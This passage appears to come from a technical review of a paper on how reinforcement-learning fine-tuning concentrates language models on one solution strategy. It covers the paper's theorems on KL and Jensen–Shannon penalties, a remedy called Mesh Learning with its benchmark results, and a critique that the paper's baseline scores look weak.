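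The second theorem also requires that responses to one question rarely give the right answer to another. Huang and colleagues explain that accuracy need not collapse on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, because this condition fails there. But the condition probably fails on MATH-500 too, since many of its answers are small whole numbers.

### Can a fixed penalty prevent concentration?

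Their third theorem shows that a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty of fixed strength can't always prevent concentration. If the best strategy's reward exceeds the next best's by a large enough multiple of the penalty's weight β, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy. For reverse KL, this follows from the odds formula that GX-Chen and colleagues use.

The theorem doesn't apply when strategies earn equal rewards, and it assumes that each strategy's reward is fixed. Suppose two equally common methods succeed 90% and 80% of the time, and β is 0.001. If these rates are fixed rewards, the optimum favours the first method by e^100 to 1. But a model can also learn to avoid the failed attempts within each method. The exact optimum over whole responses keeps the correct ones from both methods, and favours the first by only 9 to 8.

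### Mesh Learning

Their remedy, Mesh Learning, has two parts. Before training, a stronger language model writes four short descriptions of different methods for each problem, and the program draws separate rollouts for each. A penalty then balances how fast the methods grow. For each method, the program calculates the average log-probability of its correct responses, z, and subtracts the value under the original model, z_ref. The penalty is

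KL(uniform distribution ‖ softmax(z − z_ref))

If one method's log-probability has risen by 1 and the other three haven't changed, the softmax gives it a share of 0.48 instead of 0.25. The penalty then pushes that method's log-probability down and the others up. If all four rise equally, the penalty is zero, so the model can still become more accurate.

The next table compares Mesh Learning with the best of five ordinary methods: GRPO, DAPO, GSPO, and GRPO with either a KL or a Jensen–Shannon penalty. Scores are average accuracy over four attempts.

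| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, best ordinary method | Mesh Learning | Qwen3-4B, best ordinary method | Mesh Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 10.0% | 13.3% | 43.3% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 16.7% | 43.3% | 48.3% |
| MATH-500 | 71.8% | 73.4% | 84.3% | 86.8% |
| GPQA | 34.3% | 36.7% | 45.8% | 47.9% |

The largest gain, 13.4 points, is equivalent to four of the 30 problems in AIME 2026. At pass@128, Qwen3-4B gained 32.6 points on AIME 2026 and 28.8 on AIME 2025. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, from a different model family, gained 3.3 to 11.5 points on the same four benchmarks. Adding the method descriptions to ordinary training brought little or no improvement, so the balancing penalty seems essential.

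However, the baseline is surprisingly weak. Huang and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B scored 21.6% on AIME 2025 in thinking mode before training. HKUNLP reports 65.6% for the same model, well above the 48.3% it reached after Mesh Learning. A shorter response limit could explain the difference. In that case, part of every method's improvement may come from learning to finish within the limit, and the comparison may not hold when the model can reason at full length.
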